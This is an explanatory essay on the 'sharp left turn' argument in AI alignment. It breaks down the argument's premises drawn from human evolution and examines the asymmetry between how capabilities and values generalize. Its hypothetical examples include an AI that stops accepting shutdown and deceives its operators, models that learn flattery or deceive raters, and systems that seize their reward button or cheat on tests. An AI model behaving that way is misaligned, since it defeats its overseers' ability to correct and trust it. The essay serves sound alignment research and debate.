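# Which premises the sharp-left-turn argument needs from human evolution

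## The sharp left turn and the human case it cites

The sharp left turn is a predicted point in the development of artificial intelligence (AI) when a system's abilities begin to work well in fields far outside its training, but its alignment does not keep up. Alignment means the match between what a system pursues and what its developers meant it to pursue. People who expect a sharp left turn cite human evolution as their main precedent. Natural selection shaped the ancestors of humans for passing on genes, but their descendants used their abilities to reach the Moon, far outside the environment they evolved in, and invented contraception, which prevents them from passing on genes.

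Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, posted on the web forum LessWrong on June 5, 2022, claims that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far". The piece is a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's, will kill everyone. Yudkowsky is a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. Later in June, his MIRI colleague Nate Soares took up the same claim in *A central AI alignment problem* and called the event it describes the "sharp left turn".

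Soares illustrates it with a fictional team called OpenMind, which trains an AI in video games and simulated environments. The team teaches the system to pursue goals that the operators describe in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to give correct answers to moral questions. Everything goes well, and the team concludes that alignment was easy. Then the system's abilities leap ahead. Its learned ability to judge situations accurately carries over to the new conditions, but its willingness to let the operators shut it down does not, and it begins to deceive them where deception helps. The short definition in the Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* entry also describes a failure of alignment that held at earlier stages.

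None of this requires an AI that repeatedly redesigns itself to become smarter. Soares allows that such a process could cause a sharp left turn, but he points out that humans outstrip the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. He has in mind intelligence general enough to be dangerous, "the sort of thing that humans have and chimps don't".

He also thinks people have already seen most of the evidence that could give advance warning, and concedes that those who doubt him now will therefore probably go on doubting until it is too late. This helps to explain why the human case matters so much to the argument. Yudkowsky calls it the only case we know about in which one optimization process produced a general intelligence. If the case has been misread, the argument has no historical example and must rely on theory.

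### Two loops of learning

Yudkowsky describes natural selection as an "outer optimization loop". The phrase belongs to machine learning, where researchers use it in work on metalearning, or learning to learn. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, gives a compact account of it, using an algorithm known as Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning. A neural network starts with a set of weights $\theta$, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. Faced with a task $t$, it takes one step that lowers its error $\mathcal{L}_t$ on that task:

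$$\phi_t = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_t(\theta)$$

Here $\phi_t$ stands for the weights after the step, and $\alpha$ sets how large the step is. This is the inner loop. The outer loop works on the starting weights. It searches for the $\theta$ that gives the lowest total error across all the tasks, counted after each inner step:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \mathcal{L}_t(\phi_t)$$

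The inner loop learns a task, and the outer loop finds a starting point from which tasks are quick to learn. Griffiths compares the outer loop to evolution and the inner loop to an animal's learning during its lifetime. Humans get well under a million hours of experience in a lifetime, so a good starting point helps a great deal.

Selection over many generations produced brains that can map space, and each animal then maps its own surroundings during its lifetime. Place cells, for example, are neurons that tend to fire when an animal is in one particular spot. Wang (2020), in *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, notes that the tendency to form these cells is innate, while the places they represent depend on where the animal has been. Wang adds a still faster layer of learning within the lifetime, such as finding a certain restaurant in a new city by using what one already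 knows about cities.

The comparison with evolution is loose in one place. In the two formulas above, both loops use the same measure of error, since the inner step lowers $\mathcal{L}_t$ and the outer loop adds up those same quantities. But an animal's brain learns from signals such as pleasure, pain and surprise, while selection depends on how many descendants carry the genes that built the brain. These two measures can agree closely for a very long time, but nothing makes them identical.

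When Yudkowsky and Soares apply this picture to AI, the outer loop is the training procedure, usually gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error. The inner loop is whatever learning and problem-solving the trained system then does by itself. Critics dispute how well this describes real AI training.

### Fitness, and a taste for sugar

In this argument, selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well a gene variant spreads through its bearer's offspring and relatives compared with rival variants. Relatives count because they are likely to carry copies of it. For example, a variant that leads a woman to help raise her sister's children can spread even if she has none of her own.

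Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, follows the biologist Alan Grafen in treating fitness as a property of a design, measured by the average number of offspring that animals of that design produce. A healthy young man who dies childless in a rockfall may therefore have had a very fit design. Fitness is also relative. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, writes that a species' average fitness is fixed by definition, since one variant can gain only relative to others. The growth of the human population to several billion therefore did not raise average fitness.

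An animal does not need to know any of this, and no ancestral human did. Selection instead gave animals drives toward proxies, things that correlated with fitness in their ancestors' environment. Sweetness, for example, was a proxy because sugar provided foragers with calories, which were scarce. According to an article in the anthropology magazine Sapiens, early humans who could detect sweetness could seek out rich foods directly instead of browsing at random. People who liked sweet things ate better and, on average, left more descendants who also liked them.

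Yudkowsky used the same example in an earlier essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. A taste bud, he writes, is a molecular sensor connected to circuitry that reinforces behaviour, which makes its owner want more food like the food just eaten. Nothing in the sensor represents calories or genes. The sensor spread because sweetness was linked strongly enough to having offspring in the ancestral environment.

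Drives also leave the inner loop a lot to work out. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of opening the refrigerator and taking out a slice of cheese. Evolution installed only the hunger, and the author worked out the rest. A forager with a taste for sugar likewise had to learn which trees fruited in which month and where the bees nested. The same taste can therefore produce very different behaviour in different places.

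In a modern city, the same sweetness sensor that the foragers had leads people to buy soft drinks. It responds to sugar as it always did, but sugar is now cheap and plentiful, and consuming more of it harms many people. Drinking soft drinks by the litre does not help spread the drinker's genes and may well hinder their spread.

### What carries over to new conditions

In machine learning, a model generalizes when it does well in conditions that differ from those of its training. Both skills and values can generalize, and one can generalize without the other.

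In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an AI agent to run through video game obstacle courses and collect a coin, which always lay at the far end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still jumped the gaps and dodged the enemies, but it ran past the coin to the end of the course. Its skill at solving levels had generalized, while the goal of collecting the coin had not. Nobody could have seen the difference during training, because going for the coin and going for the far end looked exactly alike.

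An agent that had fallen into the first gap would have shown a different fault. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) uses "capability misgeneralization" for incompetence in new conditions and "goal misgeneralization" for the competent pursuit of an unintended goal. Its example is a system that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the consequences of its actions and one that predicts how rewarding each outcome is. Improving the first model will probably make the system more competent, but does not by itself change which outcomes the system rates highly.

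In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) also require that the system pursue another goal in the new setting even though it could achieve the intended one. If it could not, its failure might show only a lack of ability.

The taste for sugar fits this scheme fairly well. People's skills at getting sweet food have generalized greatly, from finding beehives to running refineries. The value has generalized in one sense, because people still like sweetness, but acting on that liking is no longer connected to leaving descendants in the way it was. This is not for lack of ability, since a shopper who picks up a bottle of cola could have picked up lentils. The claim that human values diverged from fitness therefore does not require that the drives changed, only that they stopped producing what selection had favoured them for.

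### One story, two questions

For millions of years, in Yudkowsky and Soares's account, selection favoured apes whose genes spread. The apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They couldn't reason about their genes, so they couldn't have done either for their genes' sake. Then one lineage became generally intelligent. Its members learned to farm, do science and build machines that could go faster and higher and carry more than any other animal. They landed on the Moon, although their ancestors had not been selected for skill at rocket engineering. They also came to understand genetics, and could now have eaten and mated for the sake of their genes. Instead they used condoms, and they would resist anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of good food with a calculation of genetic fitness.

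This is a single narrative, but it answers two questions.

- Why did human ability grow so far beyond anything selection had favoured? Call this growth capability escape.
- Why did human motives stop serving genetic fitness? Call this value divergence.

Soft drinks raise two separate questions. The first is how people became able to run a bottling plant, since none of our ancestors had more children because they were good at it. Possible explanations include general reasoning, learning within a lifetime, and knowledge passed from one generation to the next. The second is why the customer's liking for soft drinks no longer helps the customer's genes. Explaining that requires mentioning both what shops now sell and the fact that selection gave people a liking for sweetness that doesn't depend on any concern for their genes. A toddler who drinks lemonade shows this divergence between preference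 and genetic benefit while using no skill that a forager's toddler lacked.

A creature's motives, then, can lead it to behave in ways that no longer suit its circumstances even if its abilities haven't grown. Byrnes illustrates this with an imaginary designer of species, Ev, who leaves her creations alone for thousands of generations and then checks on them. When an animal's unsuitable behavior surprises her, the cause is usually an outside change, such as a colder climate or the arrival of another species.

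Yudkowsky's own chronology is evidence that ability can also grow for a long time while motives go on serving fitness. He puts the invention of farming roughly 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise of modern humans, and says that even farming did not immediately break the link between human behaviour and reproductive success. The link broke late and quickly, with contraception and other technology that did not exist in the ancestral environment. If that dating is right, capability escape was under way for tens of thousands of years before value divergence became serious. Yudkowsky reads the delay as a warning that alignment can look sound until shortly before a system becomes dangerous, though one could also read it as a sign that capability escape and value divergence have little to do with each other.

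In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, the critic Quintin Pope (2023) explains the leap in human ability separately from the mismatch with fitness. He attributes the leap to culture, which let knowledge outlive the people who acquired it. He attributes the mismatch to each human brain learning afresh from its own surroundings, so that a modern person is a new product of training rather than an ancestral person moved to a new place. Pope thinks neither explanation applies to AI. Someone could accept his account of the leap and still reject his account of the mismatch.

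Soares predicts that an AI's abilities will outgrow its training and its aims will go wrong in new conditions "in the same stroke". The danger lies in the combination, since developers could switch off and retrain an AI whose aims went wrong while its abilities stayed modest, and an AI whose abilities outgrew its training while its aims stayed sound would be powerful and welcome. For human evolution to support this prediction, it may not be enough that both changes happened in humans. The argument may also need an explanation of how human ability escaped selection, an explanation of why human motives stopped serving it, or a single cause that accounts for both.

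## The argument step by step, with its five premises about humans

Soares gave the argument in a few paragraphs of prose, and Yudkowsky spread it over several items of a list that also covers many other topics. The reconstruction below separates the steps to make it easier to judge which of these explanations the argument needs. It has five premises about humans, one premise that connects humans to AI, and three conclusions about AI.

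1. Reach premise: Humans became able to do things, such as flying to the Moon, for which selection had never favoured their ancestors.
2. Speed premise: Human capability rose too fast for genetic selection to respond, because learning and culture outran it.
3. Proxy premise: Selection gave humans drives toward proxies, such as sweetness and sex, and no drive toward fitness itself.
4. Persistence premise: Once humans could understand fitness, they kept their proxy drives and did not adopt fitness as a goal.
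5. Asymmetry premise: The pressures that correct a learner's beliefs and skills do not correct its values.
6. Bridging premise: Training an AI resembles natural selection in the respects that made the five premises above true of humans.
7. Leap: At some point an AI's abilities will spread, quickly, to fields far outside its training.
8. Alignment failure: The AI's alignment will not spread with its abilities, so it will pursue something its developers did not intend.
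9. No correction: People will not be able to put this right in time.

The reach, speed, proxy and persistence premises describe what happened to one species. The asymmetry premise is a general claim about learners, which Soares and Yudkowsky use to explain why human history went as it did.

The capability leap and the alignment failure have to happen together. Pope makes the same point in a reply to Zvi Mowshowitz under *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*.

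### What Soares wrote about humans

The reach premise is that humans can master skills they were not selected for. Soares relies on it when he expects an AI to master its most dangerous skills without explicit training in them, just as humanity mastered rocketry. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* states the same premise, noting that human brains can do astrophysics and category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, although they evolved under "literally zero selection pressure" to do either.

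"Without training" here means that selection, the outer loop, never trained humans for rocketry. The engineers who built the Moon rockets learned it through the inner loop, by studying for years and watching many rockets explode. An AI that resembled humans in this respect might also need a lot of practice, which its developers could notice.

Soares comes closest to stating the speed premise when he describes "sharply kinked" curves in answer to an objection. The objection is that before a small team builds an AI able to kill everyone, some larger body such as a state will have a slightly weaker one and will use it to stop any single AI from taking control of the future. Soares replies that the curves for record airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity bent sharply with the arrival of *Homo sapiens*. The highest and fastest fliers on Earth were animals for a very long time, and then within a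 few human generations they were machines. If AI develops in the same way, there may be no slightly weaker rival to hold the leader back.

A kinked curve is weaker evidence than the speed premise requires, because it shows how steeply ability rose but not whether learning and culture had outpaced genetic change. Soares never writes in the post that an inner loop outpaced an outer one. He mentions culture only as something his opponents bring up, and he doesn't answer them. They suggest that humans beat the other species simply by inventing culture, and that nothing inside an existing culture could repeat that success.

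One reader commented that the kink occurred in a species as a whole. No single human outcompeted all the other animals, so on this reading the human case suggests that a large population of AIs might outmatch humanity, but not that one AI would do it alone. Soares's reply about the state actor, however, depends on a single system getting far ahead of its rivals.

Soares also sets aside recursive self-improvement (repeated self-redesign), which would be the most obvious source of a sudden rise. Without it, any reason to expect a sudden rise has to come from the human curves or from Soares's general picture of how capable minds develop.

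The remarks about condoms and good food, by contrast, cover both the proxy premise and the persistence premise. Appetite drove people to eat before they understood genes, and it still does. Soares adds in a footnote that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but are not tempted to rewire their brains so that they eat only as far as eating helps them reproduce. He supposes that the rewiring would come with an upgraded mind, for which the extra calculation took no effort. This answers the objection that people keep their appetites only because following them is quicker than calculating.

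In another footnote, Soares extends persistence to animals. Chimps learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but he sees no reason to conclude that much smarter chimps would be more willing than much smarter squirrels to give up their hunger for the sake of their genes. Similarly, he expects AI systems to get better at answering moral questions before the sharp left turn, and he expects this to create a false sense of security.

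Soares explains the asymmetry premise with the image of an "attractor well". An attractor is a state that a process tends toward from many starting points, as rain that falls anywhere in a valley runs to the bottom. Many kinds of training push a system toward the same accurate and useful ways of thinking, because the same logic holds in all of them. But the well does not determine what the system uses its thinking for, and Soares sees no equally strong pull toward the goals its developers prefer.

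Soares goes further than the asymmetry premise. He thinks that becoming more capable will break existing alignment, because a system that plans well has reasons to keep itself running, and those reasons work against any training that taught it to accept shutdown. In his next post, he lists this breakage separately from the failure of alignment to generalize. Human evolution offers no clear precedent for it. Condom use and the taste for rich food involve drives that nothing corrected, whereas a precedent would need drives that gave way to an incentive to survive.

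In the comments under the post, someone writing on behalf of "Nate and I" says the post uses natural selection to argue against the view that AI progress will be continuous. Another comment in the exchange adds that selection could not plan ahead for ability or for alignment, yet ability generalized far better, which suggests some difference between the two as targets. The post therefore uses the human case to support two claims, one about the speed of AI progress and one about the asymmetry between ability and alignment, and it could support either one without the other.

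Soares gives the least argument for the conclusion that people cannot correct the failure in time. He describes the task as keeping a system aligned through the turn or aligning it afterwards, which leaves open the possibility of repair. He also grants that people have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can foresee the problem and adjust how they train the system.

### Where the outpacing claim appears

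Yudkowsky had already made the claim missing from Soares's post. In *AGI Ruin* he writes that contraception and much other new technology arrived in "one very fast burst" relative to the speed of the outer loop, while culture came to shape people much more than before. He uses this to explain why so many of the links between human behaviour and fitness broke down together. He expects something similar with AI, where operators who lacked foresight would face many alignment problems at about the same time.

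Yudkowsky also states the bridging premise explicitly. He expects the same pattern from any outer loop comparable to natural selection or gradient descent. He predicts that some readers will answer that gradient descent has less of an information bottleneck, meaning that it can pass more detail than selection can into the system it shapes. He advises scepticism toward anyone who ignores the one observed case on such grounds, especially if they do not name an equally deadly problem to expect instead.

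In August 2022, *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, 2022) turned the outpacing claim into a possible mechanism for AI, to make the idea more concrete. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, later explained in an interview, *Victoria Krakovna on AGI Ruin, the Sharp Left Turn*, that the original account had seemed vague to her and that her colleagues had each understood it differently. That account pointed to human evolution without explaining what would have to happen inside a machine-learning system.

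Krakovna and colleagues propose a mechanism in which an AI does useful thinking outside the training process. It might find a way to improve without gradient descent, such as writing documents to itself and reading them later, or searching for the prompts that make it work best. Its knowledge could then grow faster than gradient descent could add to it. They compare this to humans, who outpaced genetic evolution by learning within a lifetime and passing on what they learned. This comparison contains nearly all of the speed premise, and Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, treats arguments for the turn as often reducing to it.

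They also suggest other routes. Training might happen to produce a general method of learning that replaces a collection of special-purpose tricks. A system with a growing memory might pass a critical point. Or an explanation of how to reason step by step might let a system do the equivalent of a week's thinking with the computing power it used to need for a day's.

### Krakovna and colleagues' claims beside the human premises

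Krakovna and colleagues break the sharp-left-turn argument into three main claims and two optional ones. The threat would be worse if the optional claims were true, but it does not depend on them.

| Claim | Status | Closest human premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capabilities generalize to many fields | Required | Reach |
| 1a. They generalize in all those fields at the same time | Optional | None |
| 1b. They do so in a sudden jump | Optional | Speed |
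| 2. Alignment techniques that worked before stop working | Required | Asymmetry |
| 3. People cannot prevent the change or align the system through it | Required | Speed, in part |

None of the five premises is equivalent to Claim 1a, that abilities in different fields arrive together. Humans farmed for thousands of years before anyone could do calculus, and the reach premise requires only that people eventually learned to do both.

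Krakovna and colleagues use the comparison with culture, in which an inner loop outpaces the outer one, under Claim 1 to explain how abilities could spread far. For the sudden jump in Claim 1b, they suggest a different explanation, a "capability overhang", in which a system improves steadily at many skills but cannot make full use of them because it lacks one particular skill. Suppose an AI knows a great deal about computer security but does not know that it is itself a program running on a company's servers. Once it learns this, all its knowledge of security becomes relevant to its own position, although that knowledge has not grown.

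In the interview, however, Krakovna gives the first claim as a "rapid phase transition in capabilities", as opposed to gradual improvement. The jump is essential to the threat in this version. If a critic showed that AI abilities will grow smoothly, that would refute the interview version but rule out only one of the possibilities that the written version allows.

In Claim 2, Krakovna and colleagues expect alignment techniques to fail because the new system gets its abilities in a new way or reaches a different level of ability. They cite Yudkowsky's views that general intelligence has a simple core and alignment has none, which is close to the asymmetry premise, and that willingness to accept correction conflicts with goal-directed reasoning. None of this depends on the examples of appetites and condoms, so someone could accept their whole breakdown without an opinion on whether human motives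 still serve fitness.

They give two ways Claim 3 could come true. People might fail to notice the change, because it happens too fast or because they are not paying attention, or they might notice it and still not make enough progress on alignment. Claim 3 therefore does not require the change to be fast. For Claim 3, they cite Yudkowsky's argument that people cannot coordinate to avoid building AGI. That argument concerns companies and governments. One of them later described a broader threat that keeps Claims 1 and 3, drops both optional claims, and replaces Claim 2 with the weaker claim that alignment techniques somehow fail to apply to more powerful systems.

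### Removing one premise at a time

One way to find out what each premise contributes is to remove it and see which conclusions the remaining steps still support. In the table, a conclusion "falls" when the remaining steps no longer support it, though it may still be true for some other reason.

| Premise removed | Leap | Alignment failure | No correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Falls | Stands, for a system of modest ability | Falls |
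| Speed | Stands, but may be gradual | Stands if the asymmetry premise holds | Falls without other support |
| Proxy | Stands | Falls | Falls, as there is nothing to correct |
| Persistence | Stands | Falls | Falls, as the system might correct itself |
| Asymmetry | Stands, but with less to explain it | Stands only while training lags behind | Stands if the rise is fast enough |
| Speed and asymmetry together | Stands, but may be gradual | Falls | Falls without other support |
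| Bridging | Falls | Falls | Falls |

The reach premise would be false of people who became superb foragers and never anything else. If traders began selling them cheap sugar, their taste for sweetness would harm them. Their values would then have diverged from fitness, but their abilities would still be limited to foraging. The persistence premise would not apply, because people who cannot understand genetics cannot consider taking fitness as a goal. Developers could probably retrain an AI like these foragers.

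If humans had taken fifty million years to reach the Moon, with selection at work throughout, the leap would still hold as a claim about how far abilities spread. But after each improvement in contraception, people who longed for babies or disliked condoms would have left more descendants for thousands of generations. Their drives would still be proxies for fitness, but might keep producing it. For values to diverge from fitness and stay that way, selection would have to be poor at correcting them even with plenty of time, and the asymmetry premise supplies this. A commenter under Soares's post disagrees about the present day, expecting the few people whose strategies do serve fitness to dominate in the end.

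Without the premise about speed, the argument needs other reasons to conclude that people cannot correct the failure in time. Another commenter argues that if abilities grew gradually, developers could keep supplying new training data and fix each failure as it appeared. The commenter adds that people might still lose the ability to judge whether an AI's outputs are good, and that one reckless developer might push ahead while the others went slowly. Byrnes thinks the transition will probably be more gradual than a single training run and may last a couple of years, but he expects people to squander the time. These reasons to doubt that people will correct the failure don't depend on how fast human ability rose.

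Even with the speed premise, the argument needs a further premise about how quickly developers notice problems and act on them. Selection can respond only through births and deaths over many generations, so a change that takes ten thousand years may be too fast for it. Developers can examine a system every day if they choose to, so a change that is too fast for selection may not be too fast for them.

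If selection had given humans a desire for fitness itself, the proxy premise would be false and the persistence premise would not apply. The asymmetry premise could still be true, but it would add little support because it implies that wrong values will go uncorrected and leaves open whether the values were wrong to begin with. Soares's free parameter might provide a reason to expect wrong values, since a training process that could settle on any of a vast number of goals may well miss the intended one. But that reason depends on the number of possible goals, and human history would no longer illustrate it.

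The argument needs the persistence premise even if the proxy premise is true, though this is easy to overlook. Suppose people had learned genetics and then adopted fitness as their goal. Byrnes remarks that people who explicitly wanted this would bid their life savings for the privilege of being a sperm donor. Human drives would still have been proxies for millions of years, but greater understanding would have corrected the mismatch. The lesson for AI would then be nearly the opposite of Soares's, since a system might come to share its developers' aims once it was clever enough to understand them. The asymmetry premise rules out correction by selection or training, but the argument also needs the persistence premise to rule out correction by the learner's own reflection.

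If the asymmetry premise is false, the speed premise can partly replace it. The contraceptive pill has existed for only two or three human generations, so selection might be able to adjust human drives to it but not have had time. Values would then diverge during the delay, even though the outer loop would eventually correct them. The equivalent for AI would be a failure that lasted only until training caught up, which could still be long enough for a disaster. If the speed premise is also false, training has both the power and the time to correct the system's values, and the argument no longer supports the conclusion that alignment fails.

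Removing the bridging premise doesn't affect the five premises about humans, but they then no longer support any conclusion about AI. How much this matters depends on why a person believes the conclusion. Ronny Fernandez, whom a reader quotes under Soares's post, likes comparisons with human evolution only as illustrations. He thinks anyone who knows enough about how agents work can reach the same conclusions without them, so he could give up the bridging premise without changing his views.

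## The case that the world corrects skill but not values

Of the five premises about humans, the asymmetry premise depends least on human history. Mistaken beliefs and clumsy plans fail in ways that a learner or its training can detect, so they can be corrected. Yudkowsky and Soares think nothing comparable corrects a learner's goals. They use this one difference to explain why the same species landed on the Moon and invented the condom.

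### Where reality hits back

The fullest statement of the premise is a passage of *AGI Ruin* that Byrnes quotes at length. Yudkowsky thinks that questions such as what the environment is really like and how to find out have something close to a single set of right answers, and that even a simple outer loop will push a learner toward them. "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions," he writes. A faulty way of forming beliefs also produces a run of bad predictions, and an update that repairs the fault fits easily with everything else the learner does to predict well.

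Yudkowsky thinks goals are different. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much an agent wants it, and he sees no limit to the functions an agent could have. He thinks many of them are also stable, meaning an agent that had one and reflected on it would choose to keep it.

The standard formula for a rational choice shows where the difference lies. An agent picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility, adding up over the possible outcomes $s$:

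$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, U(s)$$

The agent's beliefs are in $P$ and its goals are in $U$. Suppose a forager believes that each fig tree has a 90% chance of bearing ripe fruit in June, independently of the others, and then finds ten trees bare. If she were right, the chance of that would be $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion, so she has strong reason to change $P$. But the bare trees give her no reason to change $U$, which includes her liking for figs. An agent with the same $P$ but $-U$ instead of $U$ would predict the trees equally well, and would avoid figs as skilfully as she finds them.

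The formula is an idealization, since real brains and neural networks may not keep beliefs and goals separate. Yudkowsky also claims only that reality does not "hit back" against a system whose behaviour fits the training signal on the cases tested but would go wrong on a wider range. For example, the video-game agent's goal of reaching the far end of the course lost it no reward as long as the coin was there.

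### One valley, any destination

Soares makes the same argument with his attractor well, the valley into which many kinds of training push a system. He compares what a system learns there to arithmetic, because he thinks accurate and useful thinking has a similarly simple logical structure. When four people tip their bags of apples onto a table and two people divide the pile, a few simple laws determine how many each gets. The same laws apply to coins, sheep and everything else people count, so a learner that has picked them up from apples can use them on things it has never encountered.

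The well doesn't determine what the system is optimizing for, which he calls a "free parameter". In his OpenMind story, the training against wishful thinking survives the leap in ability because wishful thinking spoils plans everywhere, but the training to accept shutdown doesn't survive because only the team's own exercises supported it.

Some defenders also argue from simplicity. If a few principles are enough to specify good reasoning, but specifying what people want takes a very long description, a search that favours simple solutions will probably find good reasoning first.

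This account covers both capability escape and value divergence. Human ability could spread to rocketry because a rocket designer's errors, like a toolmaker's, show up as things that break. Human motives did not move toward fitness, because learning about genes did not make sugar taste worse. Soares also thinks the well explains how natural selection could arrive at general intelligence without foresight.

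The asymmetry between beliefs and values explains how ability spreads better than it explains how ability begins. Chimpanzees live in the same world as humans and also suffer for their mistakes, yet they have not built rockets. Something must have started one lineage toward much greater ability and not the others, and the asymmetry does not identify what that was. Soares adds that a system can do impressive things without getting far in that direction, since humans are much better than chimps at a great many skills but still reason rather badly by any absolute standard.

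### Logarithms, flattery and exam nerves

An AI researcher who restated the view in 2026 begins by asking why training produces capable systems so reliably, even though developers never train an AI in quite the environment they think they have built. The data contain mislabelled examples, the software has bugs, and the system finds strategies that nobody considered.

The researcher answers that almost any task rewards general ability. If a team wants a model to memorize weather records but trains it on the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model will be poor at weather but will still know more than before. Even a model that learns to cheat on its tests may become more capable by doing so.

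The world does not correct mistakes in a training signal about values in the same way. If raters prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones, the model learns to be agreeable. The signal can also work against the trait the trainers want. A model with something like human empathy might spend part of its effort considering whether solving ten million calculus problems in a row is the best thing it could be doing for the world. A model with stranger aims that just does the calculus would score higher, so training would favour it. In this example the problem starts during training, before the system meets any new conditions.

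The researcher then compares how a capable system handles two flaws left by training. In the first case, a model has learned from a quirk of its training data to expect that answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with the digit 2. It can also calculate logarithms by a sound general method. Later it has to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm, and its habit produces a wrong figure. The figure disagrees with other results, or the simulation behaves absurdly. The model traces the fault to the logarithm and recalculates it, ignoring the habit. No trainer needs to step in, because the error interferes with the model's goal of producing a working simulation.

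In the second case, the trainers wanted the model to value being nice, but their ratings also rewarded flattery. The model ended up valuing both things that seem nice and making people psychologically dependent on it. It may well notice this, but it can only use its existing values to decide whether to change. It might drop the flattery, drop the niceness, or merge the two into a new trait. A wrong choice would not show up as a failure in simulation, as a badly designed bridge would.

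A model might also want to have the values its trainers intended, and such a model would look for the flaw in its values and remove it. The researcher accepts this but points out that the trainers must first instill that desire cleanly enough that it overrides the model's other desires.

In the human parallel, a rush of adrenaline helps someone who meets a tiger but can ruin a mathematics exam, so students try to stay calm. People also like sex, which contraception has largely separated from reproduction, but they make little effort to change what they like so that it serves reproduction again. They work around the adrenaline because it gets in the way of something they want, and they have no such reason to change their liking for sex.

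The example also shows that people correct their skills to serve their own aims. Students who calm themselves before an exam want to pass it, which may do nothing for their genes. People correct their desires for the same kind of reason. Byrnes notes that some people take Ozempic because they dislike how strong their hunger is, and others take Adderall because they dislike how their attention works. So people do revise what evolution gave them, even their drives, but they do it to suit other things they want, which seldom include fitness.

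### Why the explanation needs reach, proxies and persistence

If humans had not gone beyond the tasks that selection favoured, their abilities might be separate tricks, each tuned over many generations. There would then be no human evidence for a valley of general competence. The reach premise therefore supports the skill half of the asymmetry.

The proxy premise supports the claim that the world does not correct values. Selection acted on fitness for millions of years and produced creatures that wanted sugar, sex and warmth. On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, these creatures' values were free to vary and settled on something other than fitness. A rival explanation is that no ancestral human had the concept of genetic fitness, so no mutation could easily have made one want it. Humans may therefore have evolved no drive toward fitness because they lacked the concept, rather than because outer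 loops like natural selection are generally bad at setting goals.

That makes the argument depend more on the persistence premise. Once people had the concept of genetic fitness, their improved understanding did not make them adopt it as a goal. Many people do want children, but on this view that desire is another proxy, since few of them want as many surviving copies of their genes as possible.

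Speed is missing from the list because the explanation concerns which errors get corrected, and that doesn't depend on how long the process takes. A lineage that took fifty million years to reach the Moon would still have learned from broken tools and failed harvests, but those failures would never have made it want fitness.

Selection complicates this because, over so long a time, it would also change people's drives, favouring those who longed for babies or disliked condoms. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that this would correct the behaviour, but the goal would still be a proxy and could fail again the next time conditions changed.

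We cannot tell from the human record whether that reply is right, because effective contraception is so recent that we would see the same facts whether selection corrects values poorly or only slowly. Someone can therefore hold the asymmetry premise without the speed premise, but the best-known human example of the asymmetry comes from a period of very fast change.

### Preference data

AI developers ask people which of a model's answers is better and train the model on the replies, which they call preference data. This is closer to inspecting a model's motives and marking the bad ones, which nobody did for our ancestors. In an online debate about whether capabilities generalize further than alignment, critics argued that this training removes the asymmetry between skill and values. They argued that preference data can correct bad conduct much as prediction errors correct bad beliefs, and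 that AI systems could help people produce far more of this data as models improve.

Defenders of the asymmetry replied that feedback corrects a system only according to a measure of error, which may differ from what people want. A system could get a perfect score by deceiving its raters or by seizing the button that issues its rewards. The measure can differ from what people want even in tic-tac-toe. One participant proposed a reward of +1 when X wins, −1 when O wins and 0 on every other turn, to express exactly the wish that X win as quickly as possible. But the total is +1 whether X wins on its third move or its fifth, so the reward doesn't favor a quick win unless later rewards count for less.

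A critic objected that this treats reward as the thing the system will pursue, when what reward really does is change how the system thinks. Suppose trainers penalize a model each time they catch it lying. The penalties weaken the habits of thought that led to the lie, and the model may become honest without ever caring about penalties. Similarly, people's brains learn from reward, but people don't generally live for it. Byrnes, who is pessimistic overall, agrees on this point and gives the example that he doesn't want to take cocaine.

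The critic conceded that the penalties might teach something else, such as honesty only in situations where a human would have been tempted to lie, or a rule no person would recognize. Trainers can also penalize only the lies they catch. One defender argued that the signal that ultimately counts is whatever people look at when they decide whether anything has gone wrong, and that people often cannot tell, even afterwards. After the two talked in person, the critic agreed that developers cannot just watch whether an AI behaves well and adjust its training unless they also have a good theory of what the behaviour shows about its thinking.

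How much people can check is therefore central. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), first written for colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger calls most of that year's large language models "pretty well aligned". In his view, people could still understand what those models did by reading the record of it, with some help when the record was long. He worries about the cases nobody can check, where good behaviour depends on the model having learned it for the right reasons. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts how researchers' tests of how widely a trained habit spreads have so far given mixed results.

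Preference data therefore weaken the asymmetry, at least over the range of behaviour that people can judge. Yudkowsky's wording already allows for this, since he speaks of systems that look right on the cases tested. But the objection removes much of the support that the asymmetry gets from human evolution, where there were no such data. In a comment under Soares's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asks whether raising a child would also count as a real example of developing an intelligence. That example would be useful because parents do try to correct a child's values, with results that vary but are not hopeless.

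Another commenter there notes that evolution selected behaviour directly, whereas some AI systems separately learn a model of the world and a measure of what is desirable, then use both to plan. The commenter expects alignment to carry over better in such systems, though "not nearly enough to solve the problem", because human wishes are complicated and the data about them may be systematically wrong.

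### Whether accurate thinking brings single-minded goals

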